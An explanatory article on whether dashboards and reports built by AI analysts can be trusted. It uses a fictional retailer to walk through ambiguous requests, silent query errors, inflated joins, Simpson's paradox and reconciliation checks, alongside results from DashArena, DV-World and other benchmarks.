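# Analytic validity of dashboards and reports generated automatically by AI systems

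## How an AI system turns data into a report, and what makes the result valid

A dashboard is a screen of charts, tables and headline figures, usually refreshed from a database, that people use to monitor something or make a decision. A report serves much the same purpose with more text and fewer updates. For decades, making either one required someone who knew the database. A manager asked a question, and an analyst wrote the queries (instructions that fetch and add up rows of data), looked over the numbers, drew the charts and sent back the results, often days later.

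Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do that whole job. An AI analyst is a language model that writes and runs analysis code on data, inspects the results and reports a conclusion. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its own staff, who ask questions in ordinary language about a store of 70,000 datasets and get answers in minutes. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 such systems. Most concentrated on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and did much less to work out beforehand what the person asking needs to know. Over 90% had no explicit mechanism for trust or safety.

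AI-generated reports and dashboards usually look finished. Whether anyone should rely on them depends on their analytic validity, the degree to which a figure, chart or conclusion supports the claim that readers will take from it. A total can be exactly right and still not support what a manager concludes from it.

### One request, five steps

Suppose that in early December 2026 a manager at a retail company types, "How did sales do last quarter?" (The company and its figures are fictional.)

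The system first has to interpret the manager's question. On the calendar, the last full quarter runs from July to September, but for a retailer whose financial year starts in February, it runs from August to October. "How did sales do" also implies a comparison, which the manager has not named. It could reasonably be with the previous quarter, the same quarter a year earlier or the budget. A human colleague would probably ask which one the manager meant. OpenAI's agent also asks, but if nobody replies, it uses a default. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about business growth with no dates, for which the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days.

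AI agents often guess when a task is ambiguous. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) deliberately made 51 prediction tasks ambiguous. In one, they renamed a column of bicycle rentals from "count" to "val_1", added a decoy column called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value". Five agents running on models from early 2026 chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the tasks and never flagged that there was a choice. Guessing blindly between two plausible columns fails about half the time, so the failure to flag the ambiguity is more worrying than the error rate. Letting agents ask one clarifying question recovered much of the loss, but they judged badly when to ask. Prompts that encouraged questions led to needless ones on clear tasks, and prompts that urged caution about asking led agents to guess again.

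Those were modelling tasks, which differ from building a sales dashboard. Querying a database is closer to that work, and it shows a related weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents allowed to ask clarifying questions often stop while ambiguities remain, and that forcing them to keep asking recovers a substantial part of their performance.

Next the system needs tables and a measure, which is the quantity chosen to represent an idea. "Sales" could be the value of orders placed, the money left after returns, or the number of units. At the fictional retailer, customers placed orders worth $1.20 million from July to September, up 9% from $1.10 million in the previous quarter. But they returned goods worth $180,000 in the later quarter and only $60,000 in the earlier one, so sales after returns fell 2%, from $1.04 million to $1.02 million. Either measure could reasonably be called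 "Sales", and the system will normally show only one of them under that heading.

Real databases make this harder because several tables may hold nearly the same data. One OpenAI employee complained to Xu and colleagues that some similar tables include logged-out users and others do not. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and uses them for its own business analysis, says the most common failure by far is in matching an idea to the one correct table and definition. In its example, counting "active" users requires deciding which actions qualify as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. The right answer also changes over time. On Anthropic's own test questions, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% within a month, until staff began updating the system's documentation along with the database.

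The system then writes a query. It decides whether to drop cancelled and test orders, how to handle blank entries, and how to combine tables, where an incorrect join can count the same order twice. If the code crashes, the system receives the error message and tries again. If the code runs and returns a plausible table, nothing prompts a second check. A fault that produces a plausible result without a warning is called a silent error.

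Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted silent errors on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%, or 38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure. The 38% figure is not an estimate of the error rate of office dashboards, since one of the benchmarks consists mostly of hard tasks and the agent ran on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 69.8% figure is more informative because it shows that this agent's failures were usually silent.

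Once the system has the numbers, it draws a chart. *DV-World* (2026), a test of chart-making agents, lists what requests often leave open, including the time span, whether to show totals or averages, how finely to group the data and what type of chart to use. The system also sets the axis. If the vertical axis starts at $1.0 million, the bar for $1.20 million is twice as tall as the bar for $1.10 million, so a 9% rise looks like a doubling. Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues interviewed 16 dashboard experts for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). One recalled an AI-made chart that looked correct but had its months in alphabetical order, and a mock-up whose headline figure was a wrong number typed directly into the design.

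The last step is to write the sentence at the top of the report, which may be all that a busy manager reads. An example is "Sales grew strongly last quarter, thanks to the summer promotion." Here "strongly" is a judgement about size, and "thanks to" makes a causal claim that none of the previous four steps tested. The sentence can even contradict the system's own numbers. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent at a large online marketplace 50 business questions, three times each. In the 150 runs with the more capable of two model configurations, the written answer flatly contradicted the query results 11 times and contained an implausible number 16 times.

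An analysis path is the full set of choices (data, exclusions, measure, model) that leads from a dataset to a result. Two readings of "quarter", two measures and two comparisons already give eight paths for the manager's question, and deciding how to treat cancelled orders adds more. Competent human analysts also take different paths, and often disagree as a result. But the manager sees only one result and may not know that other paths were possible. Some systems show more of the path. For example, OpenAI's agent summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying results, which helps people who read the summary.

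### Four questions for a checker

Kolli and colleagues have human reviewers grade an agent on how it interpreted the question, where it got the data, how it reasoned from the results and how good the final answer was. Those reviewers can inspect the agent's run. Readers who have only the finished report have to start from what is on the screen, and four questions cover most of what they need to check.

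1. Did the code compute the quantity named on the screen? *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that trial accounts were left out, attached to a query that counted them. At the retailer, the equivalent would be a heading "Sales after returns" above a plain sum of orders. Anyone who can read the query can settle this.

2. Is the measure the one the reader has in mind? Reading code will not settle this one, because the answer depends on what the manager wants the number for. Orders placed may be the right measure for judging an advertising campaign and the wrong one for planning next month's cash.

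3. Is the comparison fair? July to September against April to June mixes any real change with the season. If orders in the same quarter a year earlier came to $1.25 million, then this year's $1.20 million is a fall of 4%. Returns cause a subtler problem, because goods bought in September may still be on their way back, so the newest quarter looks better than it will in the end. The recording of the data can change as well. Xu and colleagues show their agent explaining a December dip in the use of one ChatGPT feature: a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 had been undercounting it.

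4. Does the chart or sentence convey the size and certainty of the result? If the retailer's orders ordinarily swing by a tenth from one quarter to the next, a 9% rise is unremarkable, and "grew strongly" is misleading even though the 9% is right.

An answer can pass on one of these and fail on another. In one of their finance questions, Kolli and colleagues asked an agent to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before. In a representative run, the agent's headline figures came within about 0.3% of the reference answer, but it used a different table from the one the company prescribes. It also skipped the breakdown into number of projects and revenue per project that would explain why revenue moved. A reader who only wanted the total could accept the 0.3% difference, at least until the two tables diverge, but a reader deciding whether to chase more projects or raise prices would need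 the breakdown. Across 30 finance runs, the more capable configuration used a non-prescribed table in 15 and skipped the breakdown in 27.

Automatic checks also help with some of these questions far more than with others. Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR, which records every operation the AI analyst proposes and checks it against the data. If a query filters for "United States" and a complete list of the column's values holds only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the list. Faulty transformations of the data affected 12.4% of the answers delivered by DS-STAR and 3.7% of those delivered by RADAR. Errors of scope or selection, where the analyst worked on the wrong data or the wrong slice of it, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because software can compare a filter with a column but has much less information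 for deciding which quarter a manager meant.

### Reproducible and still invalid

An analysis is reproducible if another person who runs the same code on the same data gets the same result. Reproducibility is valuable, but it is easy to mistake for validity.

If someone saves the system's code from the retailer example and runs it a week later on another computer, and an auditor then runs it again, both get the original result of $1.20 million and $1.10 million, a rise of 9.1%. But if the manager wanted to know whether the company was keeping more of its customers' money, all three runs gave the wrong answer, because the figure net of returns fell. Re-running code will expose a mistyped figure or code that depends on one person's machine, but it doesn't test the choice of measure, because every run uses the same one.

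Asking the AI analyst the same question again is a different test, because the system then writes new code. Kolli and colleagues asked each of 50 questions three times. The more capable configuration changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question on 41 of them, and gave a stable answer to only one. A manager who asked the same question on Monday and Thursday could get two coherent reports based on different data. Disagreement between attempts is a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because a system can make the same wrong choice every time.

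### What the reader no longer sees

Analysts who process data themselves often look at the intermediate results, which can catch errors even though nobody planned it as a safeguard. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang et al., 2024) illustrates this with three fictional analysts who want to know how many different products bought in November were returned. Jane filters a spreadsheet and Kate writes code. Both look at the remaining rows after each step, and they find two products. Alex asks an AI assistant how many "items" were returned and gets five, because the assistant counts units. He reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. He discovers the mistake only when he compares his answer with his colleagues' and looks through the intermediate data in Kate's work.

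Jane and Kate saw the intermediate data because they needed it to do the work, not because they set out to check anything. Alex would have had to look for it. A manager who receives a finished dashboard would find this even harder, often having no access to the data and no training in the query language.

Human analysts differ from AI systems in what they know after building a report. An analyst who has spent two days on a report remembers that the September returns looked incomplete, and will probably mention it if the manager asks. None of this shows that people calculate better. On KramaBench, one of the benchmarks Yan and colleagues used, human experts scored 0.768 out of 1, and RADAR running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.738.

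Polish used to be a rough sign of that kind of effort, but it no longer is. One expert whom Dhanoa and colleagues interviewed said that some people assume an answer is correct simply because they managed to phrase the question. Anthropic reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy overall, and that the people asking cannot be expected to validate the answers because they do not know the data. The company offers partial remedies for plausible wrong answers that nobody questions, but admits that it has no robust solution. Because Anthropic sells Claude, that admission deserves more weight than the accuracy figure.

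### How many people work this way

The best current figures from an organisation that does not sell these tools come from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026. Among those whose work includes analysing data, 46% use AI for it, mostly for only part of the task. Data analysis is also the work that has most often moved from people to AI, with 7.1% of all respondents saying AI now does most or all of some analysis that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Across the ten kinds of task surveyed, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. The survey does not show how many of these outputs needed little editing and how many nobody examined closely.

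Other surveys give smaller numbers because they divide by different groups. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), from the polling firm Gallup, reports that 52% of American employees used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 18% applied it to data science or analytics and 17% to presentations, or roughly 9% of all employees in each case. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), based on a March survey, reports that 31% of workers had used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information. None of the three surveys gives a separate figure for dashboards, so the share that AI now builds is unknown.

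## DashArena: AI-built dashboards that ran without error and were still wrong

Dashboards are hard to grade because they have no single correct answer: two designers given the same data and request can produce very different dashboards that are both good. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) therefore had a model compare dashboards in pairs. They tested seven language models, each from a different company, on requests drawn from a set of 234. They also inspected some of the dashboards by hand and found problems in most of those that had run without error.

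### Pages and scripts

Wang and Deng collected popular dashboards and their data from Tableau Public, a website where people publish interactive dashboards, and excluded tutorials and templates. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then wrote a request that might have led to each dashboard, covering who the user is, what they want to find out and which controls they need. Wang and Deng told it not to copy the original's headline figures or layout, so that the tested models would make their own design choices.

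Each tested model received the request and a description of the data's columns, and wrote a complete web page. In the same conversation, it then wrote a script of clicks for that page. Each step names a control, an action, the reason for the action and the change that should follow. For example, choosing a region from a menu should update the sales chart.

DashArena has each model write the test script for its own page. If a program explored each page unaided and failed to find a menu, nobody could tell whether the menu was missing or the program had missed it. Because models could write scripts that avoid broken controls, Wang and Deng checked 100 dashboards by operating the controls that the scripts had skipped. Of the skipped controls, 86.0% changed data or text elsewhere on the page, compared with 90.1% of the controls in the scripts, so the scripts do not seem to have avoided many broken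 controls.

An automated browser loads each page and runs the script. A page is "renderable" if it loads without an error, gets its data and isn't blank. It is "replayable" if the script is also valid and every step runs without error, but neither test checks the numbers on the page.

### From pairs to a ranking

A judge model receives the request, the column descriptions, screenshots of two anonymous dashboards and a report of what each click changed, then picks the better dashboard or declares a tie. Wang and Deng trained a small model to do this on 255 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged. To test it, they asked six people with experience of dashboard design to judge 100 other pairs, with three people on each. The small model matched the majority on 79.8% of the 99 pairs that had one. It matched 92.3% of the pairs on which all three people agreed and 66.0% of the rest. Much of its disagreement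 with the majority was therefore on pairs where people also disagreed with each other.

To turn these judgments into a ranking, Wang and Deng use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that converts wins and losses into one score per competitor, much like a chess rating. Each system i has an ability θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their abilities:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

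Equal abilities give each side a 50% chance of winning a comparison, while a gap of 1 gives the stronger side about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. The method fits the abilities to all the results at once. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C about 88% of the time, and all three abilities are adjusted if the actual results between A and C differ. The published score is 1000 + 400θ, so a 100-point lead means winning only about 56% of comparisons. Wang and Deng estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole requests, because all the comparisons on one request share the same data.

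The final ranking uses 3,325 judgments on 120 requests that were not used to train the judge. GPT-5.5 came first, but its interval overlaps that of the human-made Tableau dashboards, which the judge compared anonymously with the models' work. This doesn't quite show that GPT-5.5 designs as well as people do, because the models built their pages to satisfy requests that the human designers never saw. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote those requests after the human dashboards were made.

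| Model | Place among the seven models | Pages that rendered | Pages that replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | First | 85.8% | 73.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Second | 74.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Middle group | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Middle group | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Middle group | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Middle group | 63.3% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | Last | 84.2% | 67.5% |

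Even the winner produced 17 pages out of 120 that did not load properly. The judge's preferences have surprisingly little to do with whether pages run. Grok 4.3 had the second-best rendering rate and came last, while GLM-5.2 came second even though a quarter of its pages failed to render.

### Thirty dashboards that passed every check

Wang and Deng then inspected 100 of the models' dashboards by hand. They chose 70 because they had problems loading or replaying, and confirmed a fault caused by the model in 67 of those. The other 30 had run without error, but 21 of them also had defects.

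In seven of the 21 dashboards, the main fault was in computing the data or connecting it to the charts. Six had faults of presentation, five fell short on the requested analysis, and three had controls that did not work properly. Wang and Deng assigned each dashboard one main cause, so a few of those with poor presentation may also have had wrong numbers. The defects also differ in how much harm they could do. One model replaced a map of counties with a grid of coloured rectangles, which is annoying but obvious to any reader.

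Thirty dashboards is a small sample. Among dashboards that ran without error, the standard 95% interval is about 52% to 83% for the share with some defect and about 12% to 41% for the share whose main fault is in the data. Even 12% would be a high rate for a dashboard that people check every morning.

One of the defects is worth working through, because it is easy to make and hard to see. A dashboard treated a comparison group that a filter had removed as if its value were zero, and so reported a false figure. The fictional retailer from earlier can show how this happens. Suppose that its $1.20 million of orders consists of $700,000 from the north and $500,000 from the south, and that a tile at the top of the dashboard reads "North ahead of South by $200,000". The manager wants a closer look at the north and selects it in the region menu. The page then does the following:

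1. It keeps only the rows for the north.
2. It adds up the north's orders and gets $700,000.
3. It adds up the south's orders. No rows are left, and the sum of no rows is zero.
4. It subtracts one from the other and displays "North ahead of South by $700,000".

The page doesn't crash, and the automated browser would record that the click worked and the tile changed, just as it would for a correct filter. The page should have calculated the comparison before applying the filter, or shown a dash for the group with no rows. Percentages can go wrong in a similar way. If a filter removes last year's orders, calculating growth since last year means dividing by zero, and programmers often prevent the error by making the page show 0% or 100% instead.

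A manager can catch this fault without reading any code. The north's lead over the south should not change when someone selects the north, and a lead equal to the north's entire total is suspicious in itself.

### What the judge prefers

The judge has no list of correct figures to compare with the screenshots, so it is unlikely to detect that $700,000 should be $200,000. Wang and Deng describe their ranking as a measure of aggregate preference and warn that "latent numerical or data errors may remain undetected".

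*DashArena* tested whether the ranking depends on the judge, because Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the training judgments and was also one of the contestants. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 26 of the 28 pairwise orderings stayed the same. This suggests that favouritism had little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't show that the dashboards' numbers were correct, since the second judge worked from the same screenshots and couldn't check them either. *InsightChain* (2026) makes a related criticism of older methods that score charts from their images. Those scores mostly reflect whether a picture fits its description, so a chart with a misleading axis or a hidden aggregation may score higher than one without these flaws.

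The alternative is to compare each dashboard with a known correct one. *Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) had models rebuild 180 existing dashboards, so software could compare the data in each rebuilt chart with the original. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 79.4 out of 100 overall and 64.2 on the most complex dashboards. But a model that copies a dashboard doesn't have to decide what to measure or what to compare it with, and those decisions caused much of the trouble with "How did sales do?" The direct comparison of charts also makes up only a fifth of the score, and that fifth covers the charts' style, type and text as well as their data.

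### Spreadsheets, medals and New York house prices

*DV-World* (April 2026) falls between the two approaches. Many of its requests leave the design open, but specialists spent about six hours writing each detailed marking scheme, and for some tasks they also supplied a reference table of correct values. Half of its 260 tasks involve spreadsheets: 50 are for creating a chart, 50 for repairing a broken one and 30 for building a dashboard. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall spreadsheet score, 40.48 out of 100. People who did a sample of the tasks scored between 81 and 88, although they marked each other's work and may have been generous.

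Wrong data was the largest category of error in two of the three kinds of task, making up 51% of errors in new charts and 69% in repairs. For dashboards, *DV-World* is inconsistent. Its main text attributes nearly 46% of errors to data accuracy, but its detailed breakdown attributes that share to visual design, mostly the wrong type of chart, and only 19% to data consistency. The breakdown is probably more reliable, since it lists the figures model by model and matches the discussion beside it. These percentages are shares of the errors found, not of all dashboards. The mix varies between models. For GPT-5.2, visual design accounted for only 18% of dashboard errors and data consistency for 32%.

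In one chart task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to plot the total medals won by the top 30 countries, with each country's GDP on a second axis. The chart had the right labels, but it showed silver and bronze medals instead of the total. The American total should have been above 120, but the axis peaked at about 45. A reader would catch the error only if they already had a rough idea of the right answer.

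The second case is a dashboard of New York property prices, meant to compare property types across the city's districts. It scored 21%. The agent plotted average prices, while the specialists used medians (the middle value when sales are ordered by price). The agent also probably included sales recorded at $0 or $1, which are transfers rather than market sales. The specialists counted only sales above $1,000.

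Those two choices can change the result considerably. Suppose five sales are recorded at $0, $1, $600,000, $700,000 and $9 million. The average is about $2.06 million and the median is $600,000. Without the $0 and $1 transfers, the average rises to about $3.43 million and the median to $700,000. All four figures are arithmetically correct, and a dashboard could label any of them "typical price", but only the medians are close to what an ordinary buyer in this example paid.

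In the repair tasks, some agents fixed the wrong thing or damaged parts of the chart that had been fine, for instance by cutting off some of the data or corrupting the axis labels. The whole chart therefore needs checking after an AI system makes even one small change to it.

### A headline figure that somebody typed in

The hard-coded headline figure that one expert described to Dhanoa and colleagues is a simpler fault than any of these. Typed-in numbers are normal in a mock-up, which only has to show the layout, but sometimes the mock-up becomes the real dashboard and one tile keeps its invented value. That tile looks like the others and never produces an error, because it doesn't calculate anything. A fixed figure can even be right on the first day and wrong after the next refresh. Changing the date range is a quick test, since a total that stays exactly the same for every period is probably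 not connected to the data.

Software can also check for typed-in values. In the chart-making tasks of *DV-World*, a chart fails before marking starts if it contains typed-in values instead of references to spreadsheet cells. A chart still passes this check if it refers to the wrong cells, or if it correctly refers to a total that a faulty join has inflated.

All 16 experts used language models. Seven said that AI-made charts look convincing and are hard to verify, and one, a professor in China, praised the style of the pictures but called "data fidelity" a big issue. Six pointed out that when a model produces many candidate designs, someone has to evaluate them all. One developer of dashboard tools described using a second language model as a checker, alongside weekly testing sessions with people. A consultant noted that someone still has to approve a dashboard before it goes live.

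These examples are recollections, so we can't tell from them how often such faults occur. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and online communities, and half of the participants are academics. People who make a living from dashboard expertise also have some incentive to believe it is still needed. Still, their examples closely resemble the faults that Wang and Deng found by inspection.

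### One conversation and no tools

To limit costs, Wang and Deng gave each model a single conversation per dashboard and no coding-agent tools, so the models could not run the pages they wrote. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can open a page, find that it is blank and try again, so the rendering and replay rates in *DashArena* are probably well below what a company would get from such an agent today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since then, and the models in *DV-World* are older than those in *DashArena*.

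Tools that reject invalid instructions do seem to help with the faults that software can recognise. In *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (2026), an agent used such tools to build company dashboards. It got all four single-panel dashboards right, though in each run it made one invalid request, which the tool refused and the agent then corrected. It succeeded on one of two larger tasks. These are far too few runs to establish a success rate, but they show that such tools can stop invalid requests.

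The filter that made the south show as zero breaks no such rule, and there is less reason to expect tools to remove faults like it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, where the right answer is known. In the best of four set-ups, 18 of the 87 answers that ran were silently wrong, and in the worst, 46 of 71 were. When a program failed, retrying with detailed error messages worked little better than a fresh attempt. Retries with the messages produced an exactly correct answer in 14 of 20 cases, and retries without them in 10 of 15. The RADAR system of Yan and colleagues helps more, but it still made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR.

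## Wrong totals and comparisons from database queries that run correctly

Most dashboards get their numbers through SQL, the standard language for database queries. A SQL query names the tables to read, the rows to keep and the columns to add up. This one gives the fictional retailer's orders by region for July to September:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
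GROUP BY region
```

A language model writes such a query from the manager's question and usually the schema, a list of the database's tables and columns. It matches words in the question to names in the schema, so "sales" might become the column `amount`. An agent can also look at some of the data first, run several queries and revise them. But a schema rarely shows everything an analyst would want to know, such as whether `amount` includes tax, and the model then has to guess.

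The database will reject a misspelt column name, but it has no means of detecting that the manager wanted sales without tax.

Current models rarely write database queries that fail to run. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) tested 28 models for the database company ClickHouse on 201 questions that its employees had asked an internal AI analyst. Only four models had any failures from code that would not run. In every model with a substantial number of failures, 53% to 82% of the failures came from a wrong plan for answering the question.

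### Three orders and six shipments

Suppose the retailer has three orders, worth $100, $200 and $300, and a manager asks for the value of the orders that have shipped. The amounts are in one table and the shipments in another, so the query has to join them. The $100 order went out in one shipment, the $200 order in two and the $300 order in three. A join produces one row for every matching pair:

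| Order | Shipment | Order amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 |
| B | 1 | $200 |
| B | 2 | $200 |
| C | 1 | $300 |
| C | 2 | $300 |
| C | 3 | $300 |

The last column adds up to $1,400, but the orders are worth only $600. Someone who knows the business might notice that. The error in the average order value is harder to catch, because the query divides $1,400 by six rows and gets a plausible $233 instead of $200.

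The average is less wrong than the total because the extra rows inflate both the sum and the count. If every order had two shipments, the total would double to $1,200 and the average would still be $200. So a plausible average doesn't show that the total next to it is right.

A quick test is to count rows before and after the join. Here three orders become six rows, so adding up order amounts from the joined table would count some orders more than once. The row counts can also match by accident. If order A had no shipments, B had one and C had two, the joined table would have three rows, the same as the orders table, and a total of $800. Counting distinct orders as well would reveal the problem, because the joined table would contain only two of the three.

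The analyst fixes the query by reducing the shipments table to one row per order before joining. Summing only the distinct amounts also gives the correct $600 in this example, but it would count orders with the same amount only once.

Specialists also write joins that inflate the number of rows. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked 121 reference queries from the answer key of a well-known test of AI systems and found this mistake in four. Xu and colleagues put joins that match many rows to many rows first among the common faults that silently make results wrong at OpenAI.

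A query can also double count without any join. A stock table often holds one row per product per day, recording how much was on the shelf. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) found that models frequently added up all the days, which gave stock levels about 1,000 times too high. If a shop has 40 umbrellas in stock every day for three years, the sum is about 44,000 umbrellas. Daily sales can be added up, so whether a sum is valid depends on what one row stands for and whether the same item can appear in another row.

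### When both groups improve and the total falls

A query can count every row once and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the retailer's website gets 1,000 visits in each of two months, and a manager asks whether conversion, the share of visits that end in an order, is improving.

| | Visits, month 1 | Orders, month 1 | Conversion, month 1 | Visits, month 2 | Orders, month 2 | Conversion, month 2 |
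|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 900 | 90 | 10% | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| Mobile | 100 | 2 | 2% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| All visits | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |

Conversion rose on both desktop and mobile but fell overall from 9.2% to 7.0%, an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rate fell because mobile visitors order much less often, and their share of visits grew from a tenth to a half.

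We can separate the two effects by applying month 2's conversion rates to month 1's visits. With 900 desktop visits at 11% and 100 mobile visits at 3%, overall conversion would have been 10.2%. So the better rates added 1.0 percentage point, and the shift towards mobile took away 3.2.

A model could easily produce a third answer by averaging the two conversion rates instead of dividing all orders by all visits. This gives 6% in month 1 and 7% in month 2. One dashboard could therefore report that conversion fell by 2.2 percentage points and another that it rose by one point, even though both queries ran without errors.

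Which figure to use depends on the decision. The company got 22 fewer orders, so a manager forecasting revenue needs the overall rate. A manager who wants to know whether a new checkout page works better for a given visitor needs the separate rates for each device. However, if the new page itself drove desktop customers away, the separate rates would not show that loss of customers.

A reader can check for a change in mix by asking for the same comparison split by the most important grouping, with each group's share of the total in both periods. If the groups move one way and the overall figure moves the other, the mix has changed.

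### Dates, blanks, definitions and filters

**Incomplete periods.** A bar for December drawn on 10 December covers about a third of the month, so it looks like a steep fall from November. Queries can also drop nearly all the orders from the last day of a period, because many databases treat "up to 30 September" as ending at midnight at the start of that day. Jin and Zhu found this fault in four of the 121 reference queries. It lowers a quarterly total by about 1% and a weekly total by about 14%. Relative dates can also cause errors. Rumiantsau and Fokeev used a retail dataset that ends in December 2009, and models asked about "last quarter" counted back from the current date and got no data. Printing the first and last date in each period, and the number of rows on the last day, catches all of these errors.

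**Missing values.** SQL's averaging function skips blanks. If four orders have discounts of $10, $20, blank and blank, the average is $15. If a blank means "no discount", the correct average is $7.50. Filters also drop blanks. A query for every region except the north leaves out orders with no region recorded, because the database treats a comparison with a blank as unknown. Comparing the number of rows behind a figure with the number there should be can reveal both errors.

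Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, gives an example with 40 orders, 18 of which had never been delivered. When asked for the average delivery time, the model gave 2.6 days because it counted from when each parcel left the warehouse. Counted from the day of the order, the average was 6.09 days. Rosidi calls 6.09 the one right answer, but a manager judging the courier would want 2.6. Both averages leave out the 18 undelivered orders, so both are too low if those orders are the slow ones.

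Another of Rosidi's files should have one sales figure per region per year, but it has two for the Asia-Pacific region in 2015: 173.46 and 126.78. A query might add them, average them or pick one, and nothing in the file shows which is right. A short query that counts the rows for each region and year would find such duplicates.

**Changed definitions.** If the retailer starts to include sales by outside sellers on its website in August, its reported sales will jump even if its own business has not grown. Calculating one month under both definitions shows the effect of the change. If nobody announced the change, the best clue is a sudden step on a single date. The logging fault behind the December dip at OpenAI would be an example of an unannounced change.

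Some queries run correctly but filter for the wrong rows. One database of California schools has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. Its documentation marked that column as not useful, so people writing reference queries ignored it and counted districts as schools. In another reference query, someone swapped the latitude and longitude, so a query meant to find the weather at a point in the Persian Gulf searched in north-western Ukraine. Listing a column's values, with the number of rows each filter keeps and drops, would reveal the districts. Catching the swapped coordinates would require plotting them on a map.

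A manager can ask the AI analyst for all these counts, preferably as query results rather than a sentence, because the text of an answer can contradict the numbers it is based on.

Asking the AI analyst to check its own work is less reliable. Rosidi gave the model its answers back, warned it that they were going to executives, and told it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a wrong row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. In another, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. These were a few runs on three small files, so they don't establish how often self-checking fails.

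### Reconciling with a known total

Reconciling a figure means comparing it with a total from another source, such as the company's accounts, and explaining any difference. This one check catches many kinds of error, because a double-counting join, a missing day and a dropped region all change the total.

A dashboard's total and the known total it is checked against will often differ for a good reason. For example, a retailer's dashboard shows orders of $1.20 million for July to September, while its accounts show sales of $1.02 million. Returns of $180,000 explain the whole gap. If $50,000 had remained unexplained, somebody would have had to find the cause before anyone relied on the dashboard. The comparison works best if the AI analyst has not seen the known total, because an agent that can retry might keep changing its query until the numbers match.

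A total can also be checked against its parts, since regional sales should add up to company sales. This works for money but not for every count. A customer who buys in July and again in September is one customer for the quarter but appears in two monthly counts, so adding them overstates the number of customers.

Reconciliation can miss errors that cancel out, or orders assigned to the wrong regions when the total is correct. The conversion figures would also pass reconciliation, because the visits and orders in that table are all correct.

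### How often models get the query right

Researchers test this ability with questions that each have a reference query to compare with the model's query. Comparing the text of the two queries doesn't work well, because there are many ways to write the same calculation. In a pilot for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a test on Oracle databases, GPT-4o-mini matched the reference text on 2 of 46 questions but got the same result on 28 of the 45 queries that ran. Most tests therefore run both queries and compare the results. *EntSQL* (2026), which uses real company data and private business rules, counts an answer as correct if the two results are the same, ignoring row order.

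BIRD and *Spider 2.0* are the dominant tests of AI systems that write database queries. According to the website for *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD has 12,751 questions and 95 databases that keep the messy values of their original sources. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some of its queries are over 100 lines long.

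Newer tests are closer to an analyst's job. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) spreads the data over several database systems that refer to the same things inconsistently. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tests models in a back-and-forth exchange. Brown's test uses a copy of ClickHouse's own database with the real names and figures replaced. MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) describes a test on an invented company's 82 tables.

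| Test | Questions | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0, Snowflake version | 547 | 90.3% for the top system | May 2026 |
| BIRD | 12,751 in the whole set | 80.0% for Google's Gemini-SQL2 | June 2026 |
| Brown | 201 | 76.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 |
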